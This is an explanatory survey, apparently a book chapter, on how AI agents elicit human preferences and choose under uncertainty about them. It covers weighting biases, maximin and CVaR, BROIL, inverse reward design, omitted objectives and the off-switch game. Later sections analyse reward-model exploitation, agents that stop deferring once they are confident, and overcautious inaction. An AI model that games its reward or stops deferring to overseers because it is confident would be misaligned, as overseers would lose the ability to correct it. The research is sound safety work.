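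Even a score of 0.62 can lead to the wrong choice. In Monat's example, a buyer compares three new cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three features 0.1. The table compares the cheapest and the most expensive car when the worst car on each feature scores 0 and the best scores 10.

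| Adjustment to the range | Weight on price | Cheapest car | Most expensive car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Full | 0.18 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

With no adjustment, or with an index of 0.62, a saving of $200 outweighs everything else.

Monat proposes fixing each scale once, from the worst to the best outcome the person can imagine or has experienced, instead of resetting it for each list of options. A general statement of importance then means the same thing for every list. The travel assistant's scores could work this way if the traveller knew what a 0 and a 10 meant.

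The experiments give more support to asking trade-off questions or inferring weights from other judgments. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjusted their weights too little for changes in attribute ranges with both methods it tested, but the bias was smaller when a regression estimated the weights than when people stated ratios directly. No method is neutral, though. In the 1995 experiments, trade-off questions gave the most important objective more weight than the other two methods did.

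### Weights that change when an objective is split

The amount of detail in a list of objectives also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. An objective got significantly more weight when the list described it in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

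One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items on the list, then adjust too little towards their real preferences. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tested this with employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic objectives in two formats, and found that their weights fitted the explanation.

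Suppose a traveller's real weight on speed, w, is 0.5, but when asked, they start from an equal split across the listed attributes and move only halfway to their real weights. If the assistant asks about speed and comfort, the equal split matches their real weights, and the assistant books the express. If it instead lists journey time, waiting time and comfort, an equal split gives speed two-thirds of the weight, so the traveller states a w of 0.58 and the assistant books the flight. Splitting comfort in two would give a w of 0.42, and the assistant would book the sleeper. Either mistake leaves the traveller half a point worse off.

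The utility study tried to calculate this bias and remove it, but a standard correction could make some people's weights less accurate, because not everyone behaves like this. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting an objective could lower its weight as well as raise it. It suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the objectives, and only partly how strongly they care about each. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also warn that group averages don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights.

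Comparing whole options, as the transplant study did, is the better-supported remedy, but it only reduces the bias. The survey listed two transplant rates for disadvantaged groups as separate objectives, and their mean weights added up to 0.19. The total might have been lower if the survey had used a single objective for fairness.

### Preferences constructed by the question

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if the person forms it while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had. The way an agent asks can then affect which preference the person forms.

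Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this with 336 people and an apartment choice involving three attributes. In the standard trade-off procedure, each question pairs one reference attribute with another, and the person adjusts one of two apartments until both seem equally good. The researchers predicted that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight of the middle one. They predicted the opposite if the least important attribute was the reference.

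The choice of reference attribute significantly affected the weights. Building questions around both the most and the least important attributes reduced the bias. The same people answered each version, so the results are good evidence that the form of a question matters. A test by another group would strengthen the evidence for using both attributes, because Rezaei also developed a closely related method.

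Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value, can affect the travel assistant in a similar way. Suppose a traveller with a w of 0.5 sees the sleeper and the express, and the assistant asks one of two questions:

- **How comfortable would the sleeper have to be to match the express?** The right answer is 9. The traveller starts from the sleeper's actual score of 8 and stops at 8.5, which implies a w of 0.47.
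- **How fast would a train with the sleeper's comfort have to be to match the express?** The right answer is 3. The traveller starts from the express's speed of 6 and stops at 4, which implies a w of 0.6.

The assistant still books the express if it asks about comfort, but it books the flight if it asks about speed. As with a traveller who misunderstands the scores, repeating the same question probably wouldn't help. The assistant can discover the problem only by asking in both ways.

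### When a person ranks neither option above the other

A person has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. Someone may feel this way about a fast, uncomfortable flight and a slow, comfortable train because they have no settled rate for trading speed against comfort.

One way to model this is to give the person a set of weights, P, instead of a single w. They prefer x to y only if

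u(x, w) > u(y, w) for every w in P

Suppose P contains every w from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the sleeper is worth 5.6 and the flight 4, but at 0.6 the sleeper is worth 4.4 and the flight 6, so this traveller ranks neither above the other. They still prefer the express to the car, because the express is worth more at every w above 0.2.

A small improvement to one option distinguishes incomplete preferences from indifference. Suppose the airline raises the flight's comfort from 0 to 0.5. An indifferent traveller with a w of 0.5 would then prefer the flight to the sleeper, by 5.25 to 5. A traveller with incomplete preferences would prefer the improved flight to the old one but still wouldn't rank it above the sleeper, because at a w of 0.4 the sleeper is worth 5.6 and the improved flight only 4.3.

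A traveller whose answers are noisy prefers one of two options but sometimes reports the wrong one, so their most common answer over many independent repetitions reveals their preference. If the traveller's preferences are incomplete and don't rank the two options, repeating the question can't reveal a ranking.

Incomplete preferences can look like inconsistent ones if the agent insists on a choice. Someone who can't rank two options may pick the flight when asked on Monday and the sleeper train when asked on Thursday. Both kidney studies asked participants to choose one of two patients, so some of the inconsistency they measured may come from incomplete preferences.

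Zilberstein and colleagues did offer "too close to call" as an answer, and participants chose it for 12 of the 260 test questions. But their method treats that answer as a near tie. If the traveller with incomplete preferences gave it when comparing the flight and the sleeper, the assistant would narrow w to a small range around 0.5, as before. It would then conclude that the express is certainly best, although the traveller doesn't rank it above either the flight or the sleeper.

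P resembles the feasible set W, but only W describes what the agent doesn't know. Good questions therefore shrink W, but P may stay the same however many the agent asks. Minimax regret over P can still find a sensible compromise, which here is the express. It is at most 0.4 below the best option for any w in P, while the flight and the sleeper can each be 1.6 below for some w.

### Effects on the agent's estimates, and remedies

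These problems affect each of the three ways to act differently.

| Problem | Feasible set | Posterior | Weight setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to close questions vary | One unusual answer can rule out the true weights | Copes well if the noise model fits | Can change from one session to the next |
| Weights ignore the range | Can exclude the true weights without any contradiction | Becomes more certain of the wrong trade-off | Refers to a different scale from the policy's |
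| Splitting changes weights | Depends on how the agent lists the objectives | Shifts with the list, often towards the objective with more detail | Often too high for the objective with more detail |
| The question shapes the preference | Can become empty if the agent asks in two ways | Treats a consistent bias as random error | Depends on how the agent asked |
| Preferences are incomplete | Shrinks too far if the agent treats "can't say" as a tie | Treats several acceptable trade-offs as doubt about a single one | No single setting describes the person |

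Random noise is the easiest to handle. The agent can repeat a few questions, estimate how often the person's answers change, and use that rate to set the margin of error or the noise model. For recurring biases, it needs to ask in more than one way and check whether the results lead to the same choice. If one method gives a w of 0.45 and another gives 0.53, the disagreement doesn't matter for this booking, because the express is best either way.

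People can also correct some inconsistencies themselves. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary pairwise questions with a running ranking, in which the person adds one new option at a time and can reorder the earlier ones. Ranking gave more accurate models of people's utility, and users liked it most. It also gives people a chance to notice when a new answer conflicts with an old one.

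Another remedy is to let people revise their goals after they see what is possible. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clinicians planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. They may aim to treat over 95% of the tumour while keeping the bladder's dose below a strict limit. If the plans that reach 95% come too close to that limit, the clinicians can lower the 95% target.

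Chen and colleagues' program treats each stated bound as a noisy sign of what the clinician wants, and also looks outside the bounds for better plans. In a separate user study, where people chose images for magazine covers, the program helped them decide more efficiently and feel more confident in their decisions. Their confidence doesn't prove that they chose better, but looking outside the stated bounds does protect people from limits they set before they knew the options.

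None of these methods can find a ranking that the person doesn't have. An agent could offer "equally good" and "I can't compare these" as separate answers, and use only the first to narrow its estimate of the weights. After the second, it could look for a compromise such as the express, or leave the decision to the person. This approach follows from the definition of incomplete preferences, but the studies above didn't test whether people can use the two answers reliably.

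## What caution costs

An agent that guards against bad cases usually does somewhat worse on average. How much worse it does depends on how strict its rule is and what it counts as a bad case.

### Maximin

Maximin picks the option whose lowest utility over the feasible set is highest. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest utility is 0 for the flight, 2 for the sleeper, 5 for the express and 5.2 for the car. A maximin agent therefore books the car, even though no value of w makes it the best choice.

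The traveller gains little from taking the car. Someone who cares only about comfort gets 0.2 more than from the express, while someone who cares only about speed gets 0.8 less than from the express and 4.8 less than from the flight. Under a uniform prior, the car is worth 0.3 less than the express on average.

An agent that can choose at random doesn't need the car. If it books the sleeper one time in seven and the express otherwise, its average utility is 5.43 whatever w is.

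Maximin can also be affected by cases in which the choice makes no difference. Suppose the traveller might care about luggage allowance too, and all four options score 1 on it. The sleeper, the express and the car then all have a lowest utility of 1, so maximin can't separate them. If the traveller cares only about luggage, every option has zero regret, so this case doesn't affect minimax regret, which still selects the express. Regan and Boutilier consider regret more intuitive because a low value counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function.

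In tests on random MDPs, minimax regret policies lost much less utility under the true reward function than maximin policies did. After the first few questions, the regret-based method even had the better worst-case value, because its questions had focused on the rewards that mattered most. Maximin's main advantage was speed, since it needs only two linear programs.

### Between the average and the worst case

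Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst share of the possibilities. Under a uniform prior, the lowest-utility 20% of cases for the express are those with w from 0 to 0.2, and its average utility over that range is 5.1. The table repeats this calculation for each option and several shares.

| Weights counted | Flight | Express | Sleeper | Car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
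| Only the very worst | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5.2 | Car |
| Worst 20% | 1 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | Car |
| Worst 40% | 2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | Express or car |
| Worst 60% | 3 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | Express |
| All | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.2 | Express |

The first row is maximin and the last is expected utility. In the rows between them, the express is worth 5 plus half the share, so it beats the car once the share exceeds 40%.

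The agent can also apply CVaR to regret instead of utility. Over the worst 20% of weights for each option, the average regret is 3.2 for the express and 3.8 for the car. The express also has the lowest average regret if the agent uses any other share of the weights. The car looks safe only if the agent measures how low utility can go rather than how much utility the traveller could lose by not taking the best option.

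### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used CVaR for agents that learn what a person wants by watching them. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximizes

λ × E[V] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V]

where V is the policy's value under a reward function drawn from the posterior. At λ = 1 this is expected utility, and at λ = 0 only the worst share counts. In the travel example, with a worst share of 20%, the express scores 5.1 + 0.4λ, so it beats the car if λ is above 0.25.

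The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior. Brown and colleagues used 2,000.
2. Describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, as in the minimax regret calculation.
3. Write the CVaR for a worst share q as the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − V)]/q.
4. Solve one linear program for the frequencies and σ together, then read off the policy from the frequencies.

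The formula in step 3 makes the problem linear. The best σ is the value at the edge of the worst share, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below σ. For the express with q = 0.2, σ is 5.2. The shortfall averages 0.02 over all weights, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 0.1, so the CVaR is 5.1, as in the table. A laptop using this method solved a grid problem with 3,600 states in about two minutes.

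In the first experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of a machine that passes through four stages of wear. Doing nothing was cheaper on average, but its possible cost had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. An agent that considered only the average never replaced any parts, while one that considered only the worst 1% of reward functions always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Brown and colleagues found that an agent between these extremes could greatly improve its worst cases by giving up a little average return.

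The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells. The agent saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells and covered only part of the grid, so the penalty for red was unclear. The policy for the average reward function cut through the red cells. The most cautious policy, judged by the worst 5% of cases, still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a detour around the red cell would have crossed more of them.

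A variant of BROIL replaces V with V minus the value of the demonstrator's behaviour. This measure, called baseline regret, compares the agent with what the person did rather than with the best possible policy. The variant's most cautious setting avoided red completely, since the demonstrator had never gone there. Similarly, if a traveller has always taken the express, that setting would book the express again, because every other option could turn out worse. Repeating the person's choices is sensible if their habits are good, but it also preserves their mistakes.

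Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that optimised for the worst reward function and one that ignored risk. But Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL uses for planning, which favours BROIL.

### Caution in larger problems

A linear program can't handle a robot arm with continuous movements and unknown physics, so Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) trained policies by trial and error in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. After each batch of attempts, their algorithm scores the results under every sampled reward function. In the next update, it gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy did worst.

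"Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compared its method, PG-BROIL, with several others, including one that used the same kind of posterior but planned only for the average reward function.

| Task | Result | PG-BROIL | Average reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
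| Reaching with a robot arm | Steps on the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | Steps in the area of unknown value | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In the rubbish task, the demonstrations made being in the white area look good in itself, so an agent could score well by staying there and collecting little. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized the white area, and an agent that also had to do well under those functions picked up rubbish. Caution about the objective can therefore improve ordinary performance when the average reward function is wrong. The figures come from three to ten training runs per task, and for the rubbish task the researchers reported the best λ they tried, 0.8, which is far from full caution.

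In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained with full caution (λ = 0), so the extra caution gained nothing. Training can become unstable when updates depend on only a few reward functions.

For language models, much of the work on caution concerns errors in the reward model. Training can find responses that the reward model scores too highly, and one common precaution is to train several reward models and mark a response down when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular ways of doing this are versions of one formula:

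cautious score = −β × ln E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the score from a randomly chosen reward model. A very large β gives the average score and a β close to zero gives the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is close to a penalty that developers already used.

Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. The cautious score is 0.18 with β = 1 and −0.84 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues also warn that all these rules depend on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong, so none will detect a mistake that every model makes. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which setting works best.

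Unlike BROIL, this formula treats each response separately, so the low score for each response can come from a different reward model, even if no single reward model scores all of them that low. Regan and Boutilier avoid the equivalent step in MDPs because it would give their imaginary adversary too much power.

Other recent methods guard against a model's own worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single language model that takes the worst share as an input, as a weight-conditioned policy takes the weights. An operator could choose a small share for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. The model nearly matched models trained separately for each share, and changing its parameters controlled it more reliably than instructions in the prompt. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with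 Finite-Sample Guarantees* (October 2026) applies BROIL's mixture of average and CVaR to the outputs of diffusion models, which often generate images, without retraining them.

These two methods address a different risk than BROIL does. They average over the worst outputs according to one scoring rule, while BROIL averages over the scoring rules under which a policy does worst. A model can avoid every response that its reward model scores very low and still do badly if the reward model leaves something out.

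### Objectives the agent was never told about

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, without considering lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive through it if it follows the reward function literally.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If v stands for the weights the designer wrote and w for the true ones, then

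P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × worth, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in training)

where β says how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. The training environment contained plenty of grass, so the posterior says a lot about the weight on grass. It contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the agent remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

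The agent then samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them, because planning for the average would ignore how uncertain each weight is.

In the experiments, the designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that literally followed the reward function entered the lava much more often than the cautious ones. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The cautious robot still did better than the literal one. Both did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

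Planning for the worst case requires a reference point. Suppose a travel assistant using maximin can book a familiar trip worth 5, or a trip worth 6 plus the value of a night on a ship. The traveller has never said anything about ships, and might value the night at anything from −3 to +3. If the assistant scores the night as 0 when absent and 1 when present, the worst case is 5 for the familiar trip and 3 for the ship, so it picks the familiar trip. If it scores the night as −1 when absent and 0 when present, the worst case is 2 for the familiar trip and 6 for the ship, so it picks the ship, although the difference between the trips is the same.

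Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. This reference point makes a robot prefer what it would have done in training. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the differences between options. The familiar trip could be up to 4 worse than the ship, and the ship up to 2 worse than the familiar trip, so the rule picks the ship. If the night on the ship could be as bad as −100, the ship's maximum regret would be 99 and the rule would pick the familiar trip. The rule rejects the unfamiliar option only when its possible loss is larger than its possible gain.

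An agent that plans for the worst case avoids the unknown, whether it is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer questions when it is uncertain.

### How far an omitted objective can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes an agent that keeps optimizing and never asks the person. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, the agent's reward function includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and increase its reward.

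One of their examples is a system that recommends videos. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The total worth is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four scores start at 4, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. An agent that is told only about revenue and engagement can first use spare resources to raise both to 5.8, which lifts the total to 19.7. It then takes resources from variety and well-being until both reach zero. Revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1, below the starting 16.

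The loss here is limited because the scores can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Choosing a better incomplete reward function doesn't help, because every incomplete one eventually leads to the same result.

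The travel assistant is much safer in this respect. It chooses from a short list, so whatever it doesn't know about, the worst it can do is choose the worst trip on the list. An agent that can create new options, or can keep changing the world for a long time, has no such limit.

If the agent might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the best worst-case plan (maximin) is to switch the agent off immediately, which achieves nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore make the milder assumption that the agent lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to raise the others. The person can then reward the attributes that currently matter most, and change the list before the gains turn into losses.

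The other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. In the video example, this would stop the agent at a total of 19.7, close to the best possible 20. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best state, but only if the person reacts faster than the agent changes the world and the agent leaves alone things that nobody has listed.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent can treat everything it hasn't been told about as off limits, then ask for exceptions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. The agent leaves the third group alone until the user says otherwise.

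This rule can leave the user with a worse option. Suppose a travel assistant knows that its user's w is 0.9, so the flight is worth 9 and the express 5.9. Taking the flight would mean moving a meeting, and the user hasn't said whether that is acceptable. The assistant has to book the express, so the user loses 3.1 points if the meeting could have moved. Asking "May I move your meeting?" can prevent that loss. If the sleeper would also require cancelling a dinner, the assistant doesn't need to ask about the dinner, because the sleeper is worth only 2.6 to this user.

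Zhang and colleagues automate this reasoning. Their main example is a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others require moving boxes or opening a door. The program finds the questions worth asking in three steps:

1. Find the best plan if the robot may change every unknown feature, and note which features it changes.
2. Forbid some of those features, find the best plan again and add any new features to the list. Repeat this until no new features appear and every combination has been covered.
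3. From the features on the list, choose a set of at most k to ask about in one go. The program picks the set with the lowest maximum regret, compared with the best set it could have asked about.

In the office, the list has four features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door never matter, whatever the user says about the rest. The program also skips 11 of the 16 possible combinations because earlier plans already cover them.

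The experiment consisted of 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets in random places on a six-by-six grid. The program found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared, and it took less time. A simpler method that adds features greedily often did just as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse when it could ask about several and many were relevant. Random questions did nearly as well when the robot could ask about almost everything.

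An agent has less need to ask permission for a side effect it can undo. If the robot can close the door behind it in one step, it gains little by asking whether it may leave the door open, so asking about the carpet is more useful. This assumes the user accepts the door being open for a moment.

The method assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe plan and is only looking for a better one. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers study the case where every route has a side effect that might be forbidden. The robot tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, while asking as few questions as possible on average.

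### Irreversible losses and harmful inaction

Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that sees an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes because a mistake could kill someone, but the robot can reasonably carry on because a mistake would probably do little damage.

Even an agent that maximizes expected utility has reason to be careful when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming. In the earlier example with one answer that might be wrong, the flight was worth 7.0 on average and the express 5.7. Suppose the flight is non-refundable, but the traveller can exchange the express for any other option for free after telling the assistant their exact weights. Reserving the express and exchanging it if necessary is then worth 7.43 on average. The assistant should therefore reserve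 the express, unless waiting would lower that average by more than 0.43 points, for example because the fare is rising.

Rare disasters are another reason for caution, because small errors in estimating their probabilities can reverse a decision. In the navigation task from Javed and colleagues, crossing a grey area was worth 5 points on average, even with a 5% chance of losing 500. If the chance of disaster were 6%, and the best outcome one percentage point less likely, the average would fall to −0.5. An agent that estimated the probability from limited data could easily be wrong by that much. CVaR with a worst share of 5% would keep the agent out of the grey area in both cases.

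The same arguments can also count against inaction. In the factory experiment, doing nothing was the risky choice, and the cautious policy replaced more parts. Brown and colleagues also mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy motorway. It avoids a collision while merging, but its passengers don't reach their destination, and stopping on the slip road can be dangerous too.

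Small losses from caution also add up. An assistant that books the car instead of the express for 100 trips gives up 30 points on average under a uniform prior. It can save the traveller at most 20 points, and that much only if they care about nothing but comfort. This protection still has some value, because the traveller's weights are the same on every trip, so the losses from a wrong guess won't average out. But asking the traveller one question at the start would usually help more than either booking.

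Caution therefore makes most sense when the possible loss is large and permanent, and when waiting or asking has little downside. An agent can't assume that doing nothing is safe. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may be safe in an empty field, but not on a level crossing. The agent should treat inaction as one of its options and judge it over the same range of weights as the others.

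## When to leave the decision to the person

Besides acting alone or doing nothing, an agent can defer, which means leaving the decision, or a veto over it, to the person. A veto takes less effort than a decision, since the person only has to judge one proposal. How much deferring helps depends on how unsure the agent is and how well the person judges.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a veto as a game between a robot and a person. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It has three choices:

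1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. Switch itself off.

The robot tries to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what that is. Let U be the action's utility to the person, with zero as the utility of switching the robot off. Acting at once has an expected utility of E[U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot proposes the action first, a rational person allows it only if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so proposing has an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)].

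Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero. The average of max(U, 0) is therefore at least as large as E[U] and zero, so proposing is never worse than the other two choices. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, proposing is strictly better. The gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

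If a robot switches itself off, it may miss the benefit of an action, and if it acts at once, it risks causing harm. Leaving the decision to the person can avoid both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the gain from doing so to the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action would do more good than harm.

The argument works only if the person's veto depends on U, the action's value to them. If lightning might stop the robot, with the same probability whether the action is good or bad, waiting gives an average between E[U], the expected value of acting immediately, and zero, the value of not acting, so it is never better than both.

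A veto can also help with uncertainty about facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly may still lack information the person has. For instance, a traveller might know that the airline's staff are about to strike.

### A veto over the flight

Suppose the travel assistant knows nothing about w, and the traveller will take their own car if they reject its proposal. The flight is worth 10w and the car 5.2, so a traveller who judges correctly accepts the flight if w is above 0.52. With a uniform prior, the proposal is worth

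(0.52 × 5.2) + (0.48 × 7.6) = 6.35

where 7.6 is the flight's average utility when w is between 0.52 and 1. The best the assistant can do alone is to book the express, worth 5.5.

| Option | Accepted if w is | Expected utility, no veto | Expected utility, with veto | Maximum regret, no veto | Maximum regret, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | above 0.52 | 5.0 | 6.35 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Sleeper train | below 0.47 | 5.0 | 5.85 | 8 | 4.8 |
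| Express train | above 0.20 | 5.5 | 5.52 | 4 | 4 |

Proposing the flight also reduces maximum regret to 2.8, whereas booking any single option outright leaves it at 4 or more. The worst case is now a traveller who cares only about comfort and who rejects the flight and drives, when the sleeper would have been worth 2.8 more to them.

A veto therefore makes a riskier proposal more attractive. The flight can be worth anything from 0 to 10, and a veto removes the bad cases while keeping the good ones. The express is always worth at least 5, so being able to veto it adds little.

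So it is important that the traveller reads the proposal. If they approve everything, the flight is worth 5 on average and its maximum regret is 8 again. The assistant would then have done better to book the express without asking.

A well-chosen question is worth more than this veto, since asking "Flight or sleeper?" before booking raises expected utility to 7. But the veto can still help after the question. If answers are right only 90% of the time and the traveller picks the flight, a reliable veto raises the flight's expected utility from 7.0 to 7.27 by catching travellers who picked it by mistake.

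### When the person makes mistakes

If the traveller has probability e of wrongly accepting or rejecting the flight, proposing it is worth about 6.35 − 2.5e. This falls to 5.5, the value of booking the express, when e is about 34%. The assistant should therefore propose the flight to anyone who errs less often than that, as long as the interruption is only a minor bother. Under the Bradley–Terry model, where mistakes are most common when the options are nearly equal, the proposal is still worth 6.20.

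Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and let C be the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from proposing is

σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × P(C)

The slope of π measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

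Even with the same person, whether a robot should propose an action or take it at once can depend on how unsure the robot is. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 1 point, and the person judges its worth with an error whose standard deviation is 1 point. If the robot's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 points, proposing the action gains 0.32 points on average compared with acting at once. If the robot's uncertainty is only 1 point, proposing loses 0.02 points on average, so the robot should act at once.

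In one extreme case, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

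In these models, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the agent instead learns from a person's earlier choices. The person is boundedly rational, meaning they try to choose well but can't reliably tell similar options apart. The agent can carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer to the person.

| | Agent certain of the person's utility | Agent uncertain |
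|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw 30 noisy choices before deciding. An agent that kept only its most probable estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Agents that kept a probability distribution sometimes deferred, and how they approximated the distribution made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty.

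The simulation mostly confirms what the theory implies, since an agent with a single estimate sees no benefit in a veto. The game also treats acting without asking as the same as disabling the off switch, though the two can be very different in practice. For example, a travel assistant that books without asking may still leave the traveller a working cancel button.

### When the person can't compare the options

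A person with incomplete preferences can appear to make mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who has two utility functions and no fixed way to combine them. When forced to choose, this person weights the two slightly differently each time.

Suppose a traveller's w varies in this way around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They pick the flight over the sleeper whenever w is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. An assistant that is certain w is 0.6 treats the other 16% of choices as careless errors that lose 1.6 points each, when the traveller's choice varies because it is hard. It calculates that letting the traveller reject the flight would lose 0.25 points on average, so it books the flight without asking.

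As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and assume that a person who says this keeps the status quo. If the person makes no other errors, no alternative is better than deferring according to every one of the person's utility functions. This result is weaker than the earlier one because it doesn't show that deferring is better than acting.

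Whether the person has a settled trade-off also changes what the agent should propose. The earlier traveller accepts every w from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable, so the flight is worth between 4 and 6 to them. They can't rank it against the car, so they would keep the car. But they would accept the express, which they prefer to the car. A compromise is therefore more likely to help someone who has no settled trade-off, while a bold proposal is best for someone whose preferences are clear but unknown to the agent.

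### When the agent is confident

If the assistant knows that w is 0.8, the flight is worth 8 and the car 5.2. If a traveller with a veto mistakenly rejects the flight 10% of the time, the veto lowers their expected utility by 0.28. An assistant that defers only when deferring raises expected utility would book the flight without offering the veto.

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that the agent stops deferring when it becomes confident, whether or not it is right. The table uses an assumed error rate of 10% throughout.

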